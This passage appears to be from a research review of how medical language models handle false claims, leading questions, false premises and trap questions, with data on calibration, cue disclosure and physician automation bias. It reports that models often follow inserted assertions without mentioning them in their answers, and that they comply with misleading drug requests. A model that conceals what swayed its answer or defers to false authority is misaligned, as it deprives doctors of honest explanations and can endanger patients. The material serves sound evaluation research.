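In one pair, the false evidence is an invented claim about how bile drains from part of the liver, and the matching assertion is "The correct answer is D." The main measure is **uptake**, or how often a model gives the answer that the added statement points to. Models sometimes give that answer without the statement, so the condition with no added statement provides a base rate.

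R1-14B in the table is a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All figures are percentages, and the two right-hand columns give accuracy.

| | Chose the wrong option, no sentence | Uptake, false evidence | Uptake, false assertion | Right, no sentence | Right, false assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 47.4 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 29.5 |
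| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 44.0 |

The bare assertion was more effective for every model, even though it gives no reason. The models' visible answers were also less likely to mention it. The gap in effectiveness was wider for stronger models, ranging from about 11 percentage points for R1-14B to 27 for GPT-5.4, possibly because a model can check an invented fact against what it has learned, and a stronger model has learned more. An assertion such as "The correct answer is D" gives the model nothing to check except the answer itself, and in an exam question it resembles an answer key.

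If that is the reason, the result may depend on the exam format. A doctor's notes might contain "start insulin now", but they would not contain the letter of an answer option. An instruction like that may or may not have the same effect.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also found that models give less weight to false claims from patients. With GPT-5.4, a false assertion from an authority raised uptake 71 points above the base rate, compared with 53 points for one with no source and only 4 for one from the patient. The patient version reads "The patient states that the correct answer is A", which is an odd thing for a patient to say, so the wording may explain some of the difference. In MedMisBench, patients make more natural claims about their illness, and models still give those claims much less weight.

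The discount complicates the ranking of statement types in MedMisBench. In the exam-style questions, patients supplied 787 of the 952 irrelevant details but only 360 of the 1,703 false exceptions. Irrelevant details may look weak mainly because they usually came from patients. When Linzmayer and Elhadad compared statements from the same kind of source, the type made only a modest difference.

Some answers change from one run to the next by chance, which accounts for part of the accuracy loss in the headline figures. On 444 questions that R1-14B had first answered correctly, it got 20.5% of the repeat attempts wrong with no added sentence and 73.9% wrong with false evidence. But chance rarely leads to the particular option that the false evidence supports. R1-14B chose that option in 69.4% of the answers with false evidence and in 5.2% of the repeats without it.

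Second, GPT-5.4 did much better in the test by Linzmayer and Elhadad than in the original benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. On the same three question sets and at the same reasoning effort, false evidence overturned 19.3% of its right answers, compared with about 37% in the original. Linzmayer and Elhadad kept the instructions identical in every condition and added the false statement without a heading, unlike the original benchmark. The way a prompt introduces a false statement may therefore matter about as much as the choice of model, and neither percentage is a fixed property of GPT-5.4.

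### Questions that lean towards an answer

A question can favour an answer without asserting anything. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and a question phrased positively or negatively, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" The trials were the same for both phrasings, so the conclusion should have been too. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

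To measure ordinary variation, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice, and the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. The effect of wording was statistically significant in every test they ran, but it raised the disagreement rate by only about 4 percentage points, from about 24% to 28%.

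The effect was larger in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. In the last turn, the user thanks the model for its advice and promises to take the treatment "as you recommended", or to avoid it. The model may never have recommended either, so this turn can add a false premise to the leading phrasing.

Rewriting the questions in plain language made no detectable difference to the framing effect. This may not hold outside the experiment, because a real system would search for evidence using the patient's own words, so a leading question could retrieve different studies.

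The design has some weaknesses as a test of phrasing alone. One pair asks whether studies show that a treatment is "good" or "harmful", and a careful answer to the second version might discuss side effects instead of benefits. Another pair says that a friend's treatment worked or failed, which adds an anecdote. A change from "higher" to "uncertain" also counts as disagreement, though it is less serious than a reversal. The agreement rate does not show which way an answer moved, so it doesn't measure how often models told users what they wanted to hear.

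### Questions that assume something false

Models have more trouble with false premises than this modest effect of phrasing would suggest. In one *Cancer-Myth* question, a user asks what to expect after companions told the user's 70-year-old mother that she would get no treatment because her lymphoma is advanced. Doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, so a sympathetic answer about palliative care would accept a false premise and could lead the family to give up on effective treatment.

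GPT-5 fully corrected the false premise in 42.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in only 5.8%. Models did especially badly when the question assumed that no treatment was possible or that a side effect was inevitable.

These figures are so low partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models turn them into patients' questions. They kept a question only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to notice the false premise, and physicians then checked the remaining questions. GPT-4o itself had failed about half of the resulting questions, which makes its score particularly unfair. The newer models were not used in the selection, but they were still tested on a set with the easy questions removed. The rate also counts partial corrections as failures.

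The test does have a kind of control, 150 questions that went through the same process but in which physicians found no false premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported one in about 4% of these. Its rates on the two sets differ by about 37 points, a figure comparable to selectivity, although the questions are not matched pairs. GPT-4o reported a false premise in 12% of the questions that had one and 12% of those that did not, so its corrections did not distinguish the two sets.

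A model may also know that a premise is false and go along with it anyway. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models of the time requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other, such as a request to warn patients off a brand-name drug and recommend its generic form as a safer alternative. The models had the knowledge to see that the requests made no sense, yet they complied in up to 100% of cases. However, being asked to write something is different from being asked what is true.

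### The case for trusting the context

A serious objection to treating all of this as failure is that MedMisBench penalizes models for doing what users normally want. People usually add information to a question because they want the model to use it. A doctor who pastes in the hospital's own protocol wants the model to follow it, even where it differs from a textbook. Guidelines also change. The potassium limit for insulin rose in 2024, so a model with older training data should use the new limit when the question states it.

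Linzmayer and Elhadad's results with true statements partly support the objection. When given a true sentence, whether evidence or assertion, all three models chose the right option more than 88% of the time. Relying on the sentence helped R1-14B greatly, since it got only 47.4% right without one.

It is possible to work out roughly how reliable the added sentences would have to be for this trust to pay off. Let q be the share of sentences that are true, G the gain in accuracy from a true sentence and L the loss from a false one. The sentences improve average accuracy when

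qG > (1 − q)L, which is the same as q > L / (G + L)

For R1-14B and bare assertions, L is 34 points and G is at least 40.6, so the sentences help if at least 46% of them are true, and perhaps if slightly fewer are. For GPT-5.4, L is also about 34 points, but the model was already right 78.1% of the time, so G is only between 10 and 22. The minimum share of true sentences is therefore higher, between 61% and 78%. A hospital's protocols should easily be reliable enough, but anonymous advice from the internet might not be. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a user who fears a fatal mistake would require a larger share of the sentences to be true.

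So relying on the context can be sensible, more so for a weak model than a strong one. But a model still shouldn't accept a claim that no one should believe. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) test whether models do this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about what clinical trials found. In both the question and the trial reports, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas.

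Without the trial reports, the nine models tested were more likely to answer "uncertain", which suggests that they could sometimes recognise an implausible treatment. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real drugs, even when the prompt urged scepticism. Replacing the treatment raised "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model. The models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, and the larger ones were no more sensitive to the change than the small ones. One response suggested that a SIM card might be a kind of flat, absorbable material.

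The objection still partly applies here. A typical question begins "Given these studies", and if the studies report that mustard gas improved survival, "higher" correctly describes their findings. Mo and colleagues accept that following the context is generally desirable and do not claim to know exactly where a model should stop. The stronger criticism is that the models seldom expressed any doubt, even though they could have summarised the reports faithfully and added that the treatment is a poison.

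Models' tendency to give less weight to patients' claims supports the same conclusion. Trusting a guideline over a patient's theory is often reasonable, but the guideline in these tests was invented, and a few words in an official style were enough to make it look real.

### Traps in which every statement is true

In a trap question like the insulin item, relying on the context should help, because a model that accepted everything in the question would also accept the potassium value. The models that gave way to a false protocol in MedMisBench may have taken every fact about the patient into account but treated the protocol as a change in the rules. A model that starts insulin at a potassium of 2.8 because the option is called "rapid-acting" has made a different mistake, since nothing in the question indicates that the usual rule no longer applies. The 51.5% loss of right answers therefore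 does not estimate how often true cues mislead models.

Some prompts in these experiments are closer to an ordinary trap question because they can mislead without stating anything false. "The patient is convinced that she needs insulin at once" can be a true report of a mistaken belief. Claims from patients overturned 6.0% of correct answers for GPT-5.4 at medium effort, 12.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 43.3% for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. A leading question doesn't have to state anything false either, and Yun and colleagues found that it reduced agreement by only a few points. The effects seem to shrink as prompts contain less falsehood, at least in the stronger models, but the studies use different questions and scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

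The insulin question could provide a direct comparison. With the potassium at 2.8, a researcher could add one of three sentences of similar length:

- a true sentence that favours the lure, such as "Rapid-acting insulin works faster than regular insulin"
- a false one, such as "Rapid-acting insulin does not affect potassium levels"
- a neutral one, such as "The hospital keeps its insulin in a refrigerator"

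If only the false sentence made the model choose option A more often, the model would likely be treating the false claim as true. If the true sentence also had this effect, the model would be giving too much weight to a favourable fact.

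## Confidence, disclosure and harm when the wrong option is chosen

If a model recommends insulin at a potassium of 2.8, whether the patient is harmed depends on what the doctor does next. The doctor may still catch the mistake. A low confidence rating would be a warning, and so would an explanation that mentioned what had influenced the answer.

### Three meanings of "confident"

People call a model confident in an answer for three different reasons:

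- **Option probability** is the probability that the model computes for an option. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read it from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the model gives its answer.
- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%".
- **Assurance of prose** is how firm the wording sounds. "Start insulin at once" sounds surer than "I would lean towards insulin", though neither contains a number.

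A model's computed probability, stated confidence and wording can disagree. It might compute a probability of 0.60 for option A, state a confidence of 90% and write an explanation with no hedges. The stated figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it need not match the computed probability. In ordinary use, a doctor who doesn't ask for a figure sees only the prose.

Option probabilities can also show an effect that the chosen answer does not. Suppose a model gives option A, insulin, a probability of 0.97 when the potassium is 4.4 and 0.60 when it is 2.8. If the model always picks the more likely option, it chooses insulin both times and its selectivity on this pair is zero, even though the potassium level clearly affected its calculation.

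### How calibration works

**Calibration** is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 trap questions and gives one of two confidence ratings each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The model is well calibrated when it states 60% and overconfident by 15 percentage points when it states 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

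ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence ratings don't help anyone find its errors. This model got 69 of the 100 questions right. If it had stated 69% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its ratings would not help a doctor tell which 31 answers were wrong.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this separately. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that states 69% every time scores 0.50, the model in the table scores 0.58, and a model whose right answers always had higher confidence than its wrong ones would score 1.

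### Stated confidence after a false expert opinion

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested whether models state lower confidence when a false claim misleads them. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish about diseases of the mouth and jaw, half of them with an image. Five models (ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) named the most likely diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

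Each model received three versions of each case, in separate sessions. One had no cue, another added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a third attributed that diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist. The figures below pool the five models. The first two columns are percentages and the last two are percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
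|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 58.8 | 89.6 | 30.8 | +3.5 |
| Unattributed suggestion | 47.8 | 78.0 | 30.2 | +4.9 |
| Radiologist's opinion | 35.5 | 76.7 | 41.2 | −0.4 |

The unattributed suggestion lowered confidence by about as much as it lowered accuracy. Attributing it to a radiologist lowered accuracy by another 12 points but confidence by only about one point, so the models' confidence barely reflected the additional errors.

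With the radiologist's opinion included, stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.678). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.1 to 1.4 points, so any advantage for right answers was probably too small to be useful. Even without a cue, the difference was only 3.5 points.

The models were already overconfident by 30.8 points without a cue, which accounts for most of the 41.2-point gap. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.323 without a cue and 0.408 with the radiologist's opinion. Lower is better, so both scores are worse than the 0.25 that would come from stating 50% confidence for every answer.

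The experiment had no version in which the radiologist was right, so the results can't show whether the models deferred more than they should have. Geduk and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with the models' optional reasoning modes off. They note that accuracy might have been higher in English.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can avoid the misleading option but give a wrong reason for rejecting it. For example, it might correctly choose to hold insulin when a patient's potassium is 2.8, but give the false reason that insulin raises potassium. A doctor who believed that would make mistakes with later patients. The model's confidence would be a useful warning if it were lower for such answers.

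In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency examination, which decides where new doctors train. The questions came from the 2018 to 2025 exams. The average probability each model assigned to its chosen option was between 0.91 and 0.99, but the models were right only 62% to 76% of the time.

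On 108 questions, the models also gave a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared these reasons with a physician's published commentary. Even when they chose the right answer, the models sometimes rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. Gemma-3-27B did so in 13% of its right answers, MedGemma-27B in 15%, Qwen3-14B in 19% and Qwen3-8B in 38%.

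One question concerned a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the incorrect grounds that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause, and the physician rejected it because it would not cause clubbing so suddenly.

Option probability was no lower for answers with unsound reasons than for right answers with sound reasons. The differences ranged from −0.004 to +0.020, and the only statistically significant one was a higher probability for the unsound answers. These probabilities came from a separate run in which the models gave only an answer number, so they may not reflect how sure a model was while writing its reasons. However, the confidence that models stated alongside their reasons did not separate sound from unsound answers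 either.

The percentages for unsound reasons are less reliable because no physician checked the grading, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that Llama sometimes misread correct reasons for rejecting negatively worded options. The questions were also ordinary exam questions without deliberate traps.

The same experiment shows why better calibration can be misleading. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, had an ECE 0.026 lower than the original model's, but its AUROC was almost identical and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. The medical training had reduced confidence in right and wrong answers alike, without making confidence a better predictor of which answers were wrong.

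### Questions that have no answer

Confidence matters most when a model should not answer. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested this with MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions, and found that models often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The right choice is "None of the above" for 115 of the questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162, including questions about a fictional organ.

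Newer models score much higher overall but still rarely choose "I don't know" when a question has no answer. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), a preliminary preprint, reports that GPT-6 Sol answered 82.7% of MetaMedQA correctly but chose "I don't know" for only about 14 of the 162 unanswerable questions (8.6%). The other 148 or so make up more than half of its 237 errors.

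GPT-6 Sol also assigned each option a probability. In 180 of its 237 errors, it gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.9. Only about 89 of the 237 errors were on answerable questions, so at least about 91 of the 180 were on unanswerable ones.

*Knowing When to Abstain* found that models abstain more often when abstaining is one of the listed options, but GPT-6 Sol had such an option and seldom chose it. The exam format may encourage guessing. A recent model may also have learned about the fictional organ in training. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once and did not recheck the answer key.

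Jev is a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options and generates no text. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the ones GPT-6 Sol stated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 against 0.146. But among the half of each model's answers given with the highest confidence, about 94% were right for both models. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5% of the unanswerable questions, only slightly more often than GPT-6 Sol did.

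*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA, argues that telling right answers from wrong ones and recognising unanswerable questions may be different abilities. GPT-6 Sol's results fit that view, because its confidence was informative on average (AUROC 0.80) but it recognised few of the unanswerable questions.

### Whether the answer mentions the cue

A doctor might also catch an error by checking a false claim mentioned in the model's explanation. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how often explanations mention such claims, using 1,153 questions from their main experiment. Each question came with either false evidence or a bare assertion, without a named source.

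GPT-4.1 judged whether each reasoning trace and each visible answer mentioned the added statement. A person without clinical training checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 97% of the judgments. The two open models left the statement out of 2% to 19% of their traces. GPT-5.4's trace is not available to users. Visible answers omitted the statement far more often:

| | Answers that omit the false evidence (%) | Share of those that chose the option it supports (%) | Answers that omit the bare assertion (%) | Share of those that chose the asserted option (%) |
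|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10 | 9 | 73 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 | 15 | 93 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 2 | 87 | 61 |

GPT-5.4 had almost always resisted the false evidence when it did not mention it, but it had usually followed the assertion when it did not mention that. About 53% of all its answers to questions with an assertion chose the asserted option without mentioning the assertion (the product of the last two columns).

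A likely reason is that a model that relies on false evidence, such as an invented fact about anatomy, tends to repeat it in its explanation. When a model follows an assertion given without evidence, it has no such fact to repeat and must justify the answer in other ways, so its explanation can look ordinary.

The scoring rules also contribute to the difference in mention rates. Repeating the false evidence counted as a mention even if the model presented it as its own knowledge. For an assertion, the model had to refer to the suggestion itself, not just conclude that the same option was correct. Because this test was stricter, the difference does not by itself show that models conceal one kind of cue more than the other.

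Linzmayer and Elhadad then studied when the cue affects the reasoning. They selected 40 traces in which R1-14B chose the wrong option without mentioning the cue, 20 for each kind. The procedure had three steps:

1. Cut the trace off after every fourth sentence, which gives a series of longer and longer beginnings.
2. Attach each beginning to the same question with the false statement removed.
3. Have the model finish the answer 30 times and count how often it chooses the wrong option.

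Since the statement is no longer in the question, any extra tendency to choose the wrong option must come from the reasoning already written. The typical trace reached a 50% chance of the wrong option about 35% of the way through with false evidence, and 72% of the way through with an assertion. This suggests that false evidence affects the reasoning from early on, while an assertion has its effect closer to the conclusion.

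But support for the final answer probably grows towards the end of any trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching traces from questions without a cue, so they can't tell how much of the late rise is specific to assertions. The 40 traces also came from one small model.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 78% of the misled answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, but no more than 32% when reading any model's visible answers. For these results, GPT-4.1-mini had instructions on what to look for, which the researchers had based partly on the same data. Without the instructions, the 78% fell to 46%.

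The influence of a cue word in a trap question would probably be harder to detect. If an explanation recommends insulin because it is rapid-acting, that reason is true and sounds clinical. A reader would have to notice that the explanation leaves out the potassium.

### The difference between an error and harm

A wrong option can be useless, delay the right treatment or injure the patient directly. In the ketoacidosis case, repeating a ketone test minutes after the last one would usually be useless, withholding insulin at a potassium of 4.4 would delay treatment, and giving it at 2.8 could be fatal. A long enough delay can also be dangerous.

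An accuracy score ignores these differences, unlike the clinicians' separate harm ratings in MedMisBench.

The cost of an error also determines how confident a model should be before anyone acts on its answer. Let a be the benefit of a right answer and b the cost of a wrong one, and let p be the chance that the answer is right. By the same reasoning as for trusting an added sentence, acting is better than withholding the answer when

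p > b / (a + b)

The Spanish exam awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so a candidate should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the 10% of answers in which each model was least confident were right 30% to 45% of the time. Leaving them blank would have lowered the score, so the models had no reason to abstain under the exam's scoring.

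If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 95%. When GPT-6 Sol stated a probability of at least 0.9 for its MetaMedQA answer, it was right 85.9% of the time. As a group, those answers would be worth acting on only if a wrong one did less than about six times as much harm as a right one did good. The threshold also depends on the alternative, since withholding an answer does less harm when the doctor can ask a colleague.

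### Physicians who saw flawed suggestions

A model's answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether doctors follow bad suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. It included 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

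Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

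These averages include the three cases with unaltered suggestions. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those, the loss on the altered cases was about twice the average loss. The trial put deliberate errors in half the cases, which does not represent how often ChatGPT-4o errs. It had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The trial also did not vary how assured the suggestions sounded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Wrong suggestions can mislead clinicians even without assured prose. In one experiment the review describes, 27 radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong,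 accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

A warning from outside the model may help physicians who use its suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the judgments of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

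The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it does not show which one helped. A rating based on other models could also fail on a trap question that misleads all of them. All eight models in Farag's first test wrongly attributed the cough to enalapril, and three of them could have given that diagnosis a green light.

### What researchers have not measured in patients

The trials of flawed suggestions used written cases, so no patient could be harmed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised research on AI support for diagnosis has used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again, and a nurse or pharmacist may question an order.

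*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not test how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong, and a few harmful decisions might not have made the two sets distinguishable.

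To estimate the danger to patients from a trap such as the insulin question, researchers would need to know how often such cases occur in practice, how often the model chooses the lure, how often a doctor follows it, how often a colleague stops the order, and how often the treatment causes injury. Existing experiments measure the model's choices on test questions and doctors' responses to planted errors in written cases. They do not track a model's mistake to a patient's outcome, and they leave out patients who ask a chatbot directly and act on the answer without consulting a doctor.

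## Whether trap failures show heuristic reasoning

Suppose a model recommends insulin for the patient with a potassium of 2.8. It is tempting to conclude that the model followed a heuristic, such as "faster is better" or "ketoacidosis means insulin now", and that the potassium played no part. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. The model chooses the lure in the trap version.
2. When someone asks for the rule directly, the model gives it correctly.
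3. The model chooses the lure more often when the cue is stronger, although the overriding fact stays the same.

According to this argument, if all three premises are true, a rule tied to the cue decides the answer. The second premise is needed to rule out ignorance as the cause of the error, and the third to rule out causes other than the cue. There is evidence for each premise, but it comes from different models and questions, and much of it isn't about medicine.

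### Wrong answers that are not the model's mistake

The first premise seems well supported, since models choose lures fairly often, as in the paired chest pain cases and the cough blamed on enalapril. But some recorded errors come from flawed questions, because scorers mark any answer that differs from the key as wrong.

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright measured how often apparent failures come from flawed questions. They gave OpenAI's o1 the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and it got 63 wrong. They then looked up those 63 in the commercial question banks they came from. Fourteen depended on a figure that MedQA leaves out, and 12 had an ambiguity that the question banks had since corrected. These 26 flawed questions account for 41% of the apparent failures,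 leaving 37 confirmed errors.

One of the ambiguous questions is effectively a trap question. A 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease keeps losing things around the house, and her urine contains bacteria. The cue is the positive urine test, and the lure is an antibiotic. The right answer is no treatment, because bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection usually need none. But MedQA's version can be read to mean that her mental state changed recently, which could be a symptom of infection, so a model's choice of an antibiotic would be defensible. In the corrected version, her forgetfulness fits her known dementia.

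The audit covered only the questions o1 got wrong, so it doesn't show how common such flaws are in MedQA as a whole. But traps made by editing these questions could have the same flaws, and models seldom point them out. Of the 26 flawed questions, o1 and o3-mini flagged none, and a version of GPT-5.2 flagged six.

Chance accounts for little of GPT-5.4's error on CORE-100, the matched everyday scenarios, because the model tends to fail on the same prompts each time. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 85.3% of the 400 prompts correctly on all seven attempts. Its average accuracy was about 87%, so it was right only about one time in eight on the remaining prompts.

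Weaker models are less consistent. Qwen3-32B was right on 78.3% of its attempts at the trap versions in HOB, the larger everyday set, but it got only 47.9% of these questions right on all ten attempts. That is still far more than the roughly 9% expected if it had the same 78.3% chance on every question, so some questions reliably mislead it more than others.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

It is common knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the car wash error. Missing knowledge is a much more plausible explanation for errors about drugs, because small models have learned far fewer contraindications than uses. Asking about the contraindication in a separate question can rule out this explanation.

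A model that answers a direct question about a rule correctly may still not think of the rule in a patient case. The question "At what potassium level should a doctor delay insulin?" mentions potassium and insulin together, which makes the rule easy to recall. In a case, the reader has to make that connection. A medical student can answer the direct question correctly and still not think of the rule when a chart lists twenty results.

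In the March 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model was right on all ten attempts. By this measure, 14 models averaged 59.2% when the overriding fact was implicit and 74.5% when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers took the difference as evidence that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to infer that it applies.

The later version withdraws that reading because the prompts differ in more than how openly they state the fact. In the car wash family, the most explicit prompt says the car is parked at home and asks how to get it to the car wash, rather than offering a choice between walking and driving. Models could score better on this new question even if the added information made no difference.

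Another problem is that the March scores for hints and for implicit prompts seem to be averages over different sets of prompts, and one set may have been easier. Every model's hint score is a multiple of 1/37, but the scores for implicit prompts are not.

CORE-100's extra clauses allow a cleaner comparison. Three models improved substantially when a clause stated the missing fact, so failure to infer that fact is a reasonable explanation for many of their errors.

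In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that recognise a problem still choose the lure. Their 959 multiple-choice questions concern general facts, not medicine. Each comes with a true statement about the wrong time, place or subject. For example, a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the statement gives the 2016 figure, which is the lure. The medical equivalent would be a chart showing last month's normal potassium for a patient whose potassium is now 2.8.

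The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and required them to reply with a single letter and no reasoning trace. On questions that each model had answered correctly without any statement, adding the true but inapplicable statement moved 29.3% of answers to the lure, while adding a false statement about the right date moved 75.4%.

For 200 of the questions, the researchers also asked each model, in a separate request, whether the statement applied. The models recognised the mismatch in 62.4% of cases. They chose the lure on 66.1% of the questions where they judged the statement applicable, and still chose it on 20.3% of those where they correctly judged it inapplicable.

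Much of the 20.3% comes from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the lure on 62.3% of the questions whose mismatch it had identified. The other five models averaged about 12%. Some of the original right answers were also lucky. When Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right with the options in three different orders, the overall lure rate on the 200 questions fell from 27.7% to 18.4%.

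The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have detected the mismatch while it was answering. Similarly, asking about potassium separately shows that the model can state the rule, but not that the rule influenced its choice between insulin and potassium.

### Answers that follow the strength of the cue

The simplest evidence for the third premise is that accuracy on HOB rose as the cue weakened. The March version reported no such trend, with accuracy of 62.8% for strong cues, 56.2% for medium ones and 59.6% for weak ones, and concluded that even a weak cue was enough to disrupt the reasoning. The later analysis compares the same 19 scenarios at each strength and counts every attempt separately. Using the same scenarios makes the trend more believable, although some of the weak cues still add a reason for the right answer, which could also raise accuracy.

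Li and colleagues examined the effect of distance in more detail with seven open models. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model the car wash question, followed by the word "Final:", and read the probabilities it assigns to WALK and DRIVE as the answer. The model generates no text.
2. Compute a score, s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE). A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means that walking is ten times as likely.
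3. Repeat this for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, averaging over five phrasings each time.
4. Do the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer really does depend on the distance.

If the need to bring the car determines the car wash answer, the car wash score should stay constant and below zero at every distance. The coffee shop score should start above zero and fall below it as the walk gets longer.

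For all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee shop curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The overriding fact only shifted the car wash curve towards driving and did not make it flat.

| | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | First distance favouring driving, car wash | First distance favouring driving, coffee shop | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
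| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | none up to 100 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

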